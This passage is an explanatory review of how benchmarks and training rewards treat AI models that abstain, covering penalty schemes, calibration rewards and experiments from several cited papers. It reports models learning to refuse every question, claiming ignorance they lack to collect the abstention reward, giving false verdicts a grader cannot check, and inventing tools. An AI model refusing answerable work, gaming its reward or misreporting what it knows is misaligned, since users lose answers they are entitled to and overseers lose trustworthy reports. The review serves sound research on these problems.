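Qwen and Gemini have similar averages, but Qwen often changes its verdict between runs, while Gemini usually repeats the same one. Checking for disagreement between runs would therefore catch more of Qwen's unwarranted numbers but would seldom expose Gemini's mistakes.

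Three runs give only a rough picture, so the researchers also had Astra, GLM 5.3 and Qwen attempt each of 45 tasks ten times. On the right-or-wrong tasks, Astra's results barely depended on the number of attempts. The other two were almost as likely as Astra to pass at least once in five attempts, but far less likely to pass all five. A leaderboard that kept each model's best attempt would hide most of this difference.

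Leban and colleagues resampled each exam's tasks 10,000 times to estimate whether different questions would have changed the ranking, which repeating the same exam doesn't show. On the realistic exam, Astra stayed in first or second place, but the models ranked second to seventh were too close to order. The hard exam separated its top four models from the rest.

### What to report

Ravikumar proposes four changes to how benchmarks report results:

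- Graders should record correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions as three separate outcomes.
- Papers should report abstention rates alongside accuracy, broken down by type of problem.
- Benchmarks should identify the types of problem for which abstention is correct.
- Where models state probabilities, papers should also report how well those probabilities match the results.

Ravikumar would publish the ranking at a range of penalties instead of choosing one, so that readers can use the ranking that matches how serious a wrong answer is for them. Varying a single threshold between 0 and 1 covers every set of rewards in which a correct answer earns more than an abstention and a wrong answer earns no more than an abstention.

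Including a program that always abstains makes such a table easier to read. Ravikumar applies two penalties to published results from 2024 models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Four of the rows, in points per 100 questions, are:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
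| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy of the eight models but ranked sixth at L = 1. Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first at L = 2, mainly because it declined to answer three-quarters of the questions. The program that always abstains beat all eight models at both penalties, because no model's answers were right often enough to score better than abstaining.

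Results for a benchmark with unidentified questions should include missed abstentions as a share of all unidentified questions and false abstentions as a share of all identified ones. They should also include the share of matched pairs with both halves right, the share of questions right in every run, and the cheap strategies' scores.

A model that answers only when it is confident will tend to look better calibrated, so Ravikumar warns against comparing calibration between models that answer different shares of the questions. An overall abstention rate can hide unequal treatment. A model might decline more medical questions in Swahili because it knows less in that language, or it might decline Swahili questions that it could answer correctly. Reporting its accuracy on the questions it does answer, for groups of equal difficulty, helps distinguish the two.

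The proposals also depend on a correct answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of questions on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and in 57% of the virology questions it checked. A model that sensibly declines to answer a faulty question scores lower than one that repeats the key's mistake.

Ravikumar considers abstention ready for scoring only where the task itself has no answer, as with unidentified targets, and not where a particular model lacks the knowledge. The proposals cover separate answers that a grader can mark as correct, wrong or declined. They don't cover long reports or conversations, where a model may commit to one claim and hedge the next. They also include no method for combining abstentions with interval scores, the step where the *CausalDS* total goes wrong.

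Ravikumar argues that changing benchmarks is necessary for reliable abstention but not sufficient. According to Ravikumar, the claim of necessity would be false if better training brought the error rate on unanswerable questions below 10% without any change in scoring. GPT-6 Astra's error rate on these questions in *CausalDS* was already below 10% on both exams, but the results don't show whether OpenAI achieved this without rewarding abstention.

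## Whether such scoring makes models more honest

A better score can change models if developers use it as a reward in training or to decide which model to release. Researchers have tested such rewards many times since 2025, mostly on small open models. Release decisions happen inside companies and are much harder to observe.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*. The model answers the same question several times, a grader rewards each response, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose one of eight responses is right, four are wrong and three say "I don't know". If only right answers earn anything, wrong answers and "I don't know" fall equally far below the average. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, the average is −0.375, so "I don't know" is above it and becomes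 more common. If instead four responses were right and one wrong, the average would be 0.375 and "I don't know" would become rarer.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this three-way reward to train two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when it could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
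|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" for questions the model always failed | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward halved wrong answers and lowered correct answers by 3.7 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with the three-way reward declined to answer 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong.

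Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for "I don't know" on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This did slightly worse, which they attribute to the labels going out of date as the model learned. Labels for unidentified quantities wouldn't go out of date, because training the model doesn't change what the data can identify.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with different penalties for wrong answers, a method they call reinforced hesitation. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition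 mathematics. Some entries below were calculated by subtraction from the published figures, and scores are in points per 100 problems.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60.1 | 35.4 |

At each of these two penalties, the model trained on that penalty scores best. So rewards change behavior roughly in the intended direction.

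Merely announcing a penalty did much less. Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 leading models of penalties as high as 100 for wrong answers on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, even though they got more than 10% wrong. In the later open-rubric experiment on SimpleQA, models responded more to stated penalties, but still too little.

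Ideally, one model would adapt to whatever penalty the instructions state. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by putting a randomly drawn penalty in each problem's prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

### When training teaches a model to refuse everything

With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model declined every puzzle. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even though a perfectly rational test-taker would still answer the questions it knows.

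Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 and a model is right 60% of the time. Its average answer earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so training makes it less likely to answer. This change partly carries over to other questions, including those the model gets right 95% of the time, where answering earns 0.8 on average. Once answers are rare, training includes too few of them to correct the mistake. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but that pull weakens at the same rate as answers become rare. The average reward rises from −0.6 to 0, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in Che and colleagues' tests stopped answering questions it could still solve.

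A common variant of the training method also removes the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, the answer gets a credit of +2.6 if right and −2.6 if wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

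Other experiments found similar problems. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of questions. *KARL* (2026) reports early over-abstention that further training couldn't reverse. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the reward for abstaining was raised from −1, the same as for a wrong answer, to 0, and most of the change in abstention came between −1 and −0.9. Wei and colleagues had seen a more gradual response, with abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34% at rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

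Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer a rule for avoiding collapse. Let p be the model's accuracy when it answers, r the reward for a right answer and b the reward for "I don't know". The model should keep answering if pr is greater than b. Their school-mathematics model started with an accuracy of 70%, so if a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" should earn less than 0.70. They tested the rule in seven settings, including logic and code, and none of the runs that satisfied it collapsed.

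They also point out that a grader can't check whether "I don't know" is true. A model that could have solved the problem can get the reward by claiming ignorance, so a model that abstains more often isn't necessarily more honest. In a related logic task, they trained a model until it routinely gave a false verdict that the grader couldn't check. A simple classifier could still recover the true verdict from the model's internal activations.

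Varying the reward for abstaining from question to question might help, but it can worsen the effect of a faulty answer key. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining, where p is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. On the two-world hospital question, a model that always answers "0" succeeds 60% of the time, so abstaining, the only justified response, would score −0.2.

The results also depend on the grader. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a small Qwen model earned 0.85 for answering "I don't know" to factual questions. It learned to decline 38% of them when graded against an answer key but only 17% when graded by another language model, and its wrong answers rose from 16% to 33%. For quantities the data cannot identify, a benchmark author can avoid this problem by proving that each label is correct.

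### Rewarding accurate confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model always answer and state how confident it is. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Reporting any other confidence lowers the expected reward, and choosing an answer more likely to be right raises it, so the model can't gain by giving up accuracy for calibration.

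This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

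| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, about half of the original error remained, whereas ordinary training had increased it.

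Like an error penalty, this reward can't fix an answer key that contains the simulated effect. On the two-world question, "0, with 60% confidence" earns 0.36, the highest possible average score.

Che and colleagues favor this approach over rewarding abstention. The model always answers during training, so it can't learn to stop answering, and the user applies a confidence threshold afterward. But when Mohamadi and colleagues compared a similar method with reinforced hesitation on mathematics, reinforced hesitation scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the calibration reward by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

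### Mathematics training and invented tools

Rewards can also make models worse at declining in tasks they weren't trained on. In the *Reasoning Trap* experiment mentioned earlier, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a model on school mathematics and tested it with requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as a clock for telling the time in a particular town. They gave the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool. As its mathematics scores rose, it invented or misused tools more often in both cases.

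It is tempting to blame a reward that pays only for answers, but another of their experiments complicates this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, with the same data and reward, either with or without a written reasoning step:

| Training | Invents a tool when it has none | Fails when it has an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
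| Tool use with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning in general. But the version without reasoning also learned much less of the task, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of more successful training. They also didn't test a reward that gave credit for admitting that a tool was missing.

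An instruction not to use tools that weren't provided barely helped. Training on examples of honest refusals lowered the first failure rate from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the score on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

The kind of task probably matters too. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard training method gives a lucky guess as much credit as a reasoned answer, which encourages guessing when there are few possible answers. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that even an accuracy-only reward improved abstention.

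### From unknown facts to unidentified quantities

There seems to be no published test of whether a model that has learned to say "I don't know" about obscure facts would also decline to estimate a treatment effect that the data cannot identify.

There is good reason to doubt that such scoring makes models more honest, because training can reinforce declining to answer only if the model sometimes declines. Invented facts often change from one attempt to the next, but a model can give the same wrong answer to an instrument question every time. If all eight responses give the same unwarranted number, they all earn −1 and none scores above average, so training changes nothing, however large the penalty is.

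One remedy is to begin training with examples of correct refusals. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) first teaches a model to judge whether a question is answerable, then rewards it for abstaining when information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to name the missing information after they refuse. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also rewards asking for the missing premise or giving a conditional answer. A conditional answer could be "15 points, if tutoring helps every pupil equally".

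Evidence from inside models is inconclusive. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, or probes, to detect unanswerable questions from the internal activations of six models. A probe's score is how often it ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one, so chance is 0.5. Probes trained to detect missing information in one set of mathematics problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another set. Probes trained on questions nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of those sets. But controlling for wording narrowed that gap in several models, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of unanswerable question share an internal signal. The study also didn't test whether the signals affect what models do, or whether probes can detect questions about known facts that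 a particular model hasn't learned.

The closest behavioral test is *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, by an unrelated researcher, YaJie Yin (2026). Yin told a 14-billion-parameter model to act on flawed analyses, such as ones with a confounder, but did not ask it whether they were sound. Before training, the model correctly refused 10 of 40 times, although it spotted the flaw 75% to 85% of the time when asked to evaluate the claim. After training on similar cases, it refused all 40 times and wrongly rejected only 1.1% of 281 sound claims.

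A control model trained on the same material with the answers shuffled rejected 91.1% of the sound claims, so correct labels were essential. This is encouraging for training directly on unidentified questions, but it isn't evidence that training on factual questions transfers to them. Imitating good answers alone reached 100%, so we can't tell from this experiment what the reward added. The final ratings also came from language models instead of human experts.

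Skeptics can reasonably say that a model trained this way learns what unanswerable questions tend to look like. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a separate paper with the same title, tested models on altered questions about images. The models declined 78.5% of the time when the question was visibly flawed, for example because it mentioned something that didn't exist, but only 26.2% when the image lacked necessary information. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) trains a different kind of network to report whether an effect is identifiable. According to the paper, the network learns patterns that accompanied identifiability in its training data rather than analyzing the assumptions identifiability depends on.

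A decisive experiment would train four copies of one model:

- one on factual questions with an accuracy reward;
- one on the same questions with a three-way reward;
- one with "I don't know" rewarded on randomly chosen factual questions, until it declines as often as the second copy;
- one on matched pairs of identified and unidentified causal questions.

All four copies would then answer new matched pairs of questions with unfamiliar causal structures. If the fourth copy had trained only on hidden common causes, for example, the test could use instruments and the parcel-weighing problems. Leban and colleagues' *CausalDS* generator could supply many of the causal questions.

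If the second copy got both halves right on more pairs than the first and third did, abstention would have transferred. If it declined more often on both halves, it would have learned general caution. With 400 pairs, a rise from 30% to 40% would be about three standard errors. Each copy should still be trained several times, because runs can end very differently. Running the test without inviting abstention would show whether the behavior persists when the model isn't obviously being tested.

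### Which models developers release

Ravikumar distinguishes between the training reward, the choice of which model to release, and decisions about how to deploy it. Benchmark reform mainly targets the choice of model.

Anthropic's net score for Claude Opus 4.6 is one sign that scores that account for abstention have reached developers, though accuracy still counts for more than the hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Neither fact shows what the companies optimized. Developers normally publish results only for the model they release. To learn whether a score influenced which model they chose, outsiders would need each candidate's accuracy and abstention results and the reason for the choice.

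Ravikumar takes seriously the objection that reform may be unnecessary because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already improved abstention through training aimed at honesty. In reply, Ravikumar conjectures that such training helps when a model detects its own uncertainty, but helps less when the model is mistakenly confident that it has the answer. Models that treat the instrument as settling the irrigation question are an example of such mistaken confidence.

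Commercial pressure could also outweigh the influence of any benchmark. The mathematics model trained with a penalty of 10 made far fewer errors, but it gave 26 fewer correct answers per 100 problems. A company worried about losing customers may not accept that loss.

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest recovering some of the lost answers by passing each declined question to a less cautious model. On the mathematics problems, a chain of four models, trained with penalties from 10 down to 1, answered 88.5% correctly and 6.9% wrongly. A single model trained without a penalty answered about as many correctly but 11.4% wrongly. They also asked the same model again until it answered, which raised the puzzle model's accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%.

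Retrying when a model declines to answer would undo the benefit of abstention for unidentified quantities. A model that correctly declines 90% of the time has an 81% chance of giving at least one number in 16 independent attempts. A product that retries therefore needs to distinguish between the two ways of declining. It can pass "I don't know" to another model, but it should return "not identifiable" to the user with a request for better data or an assumption.
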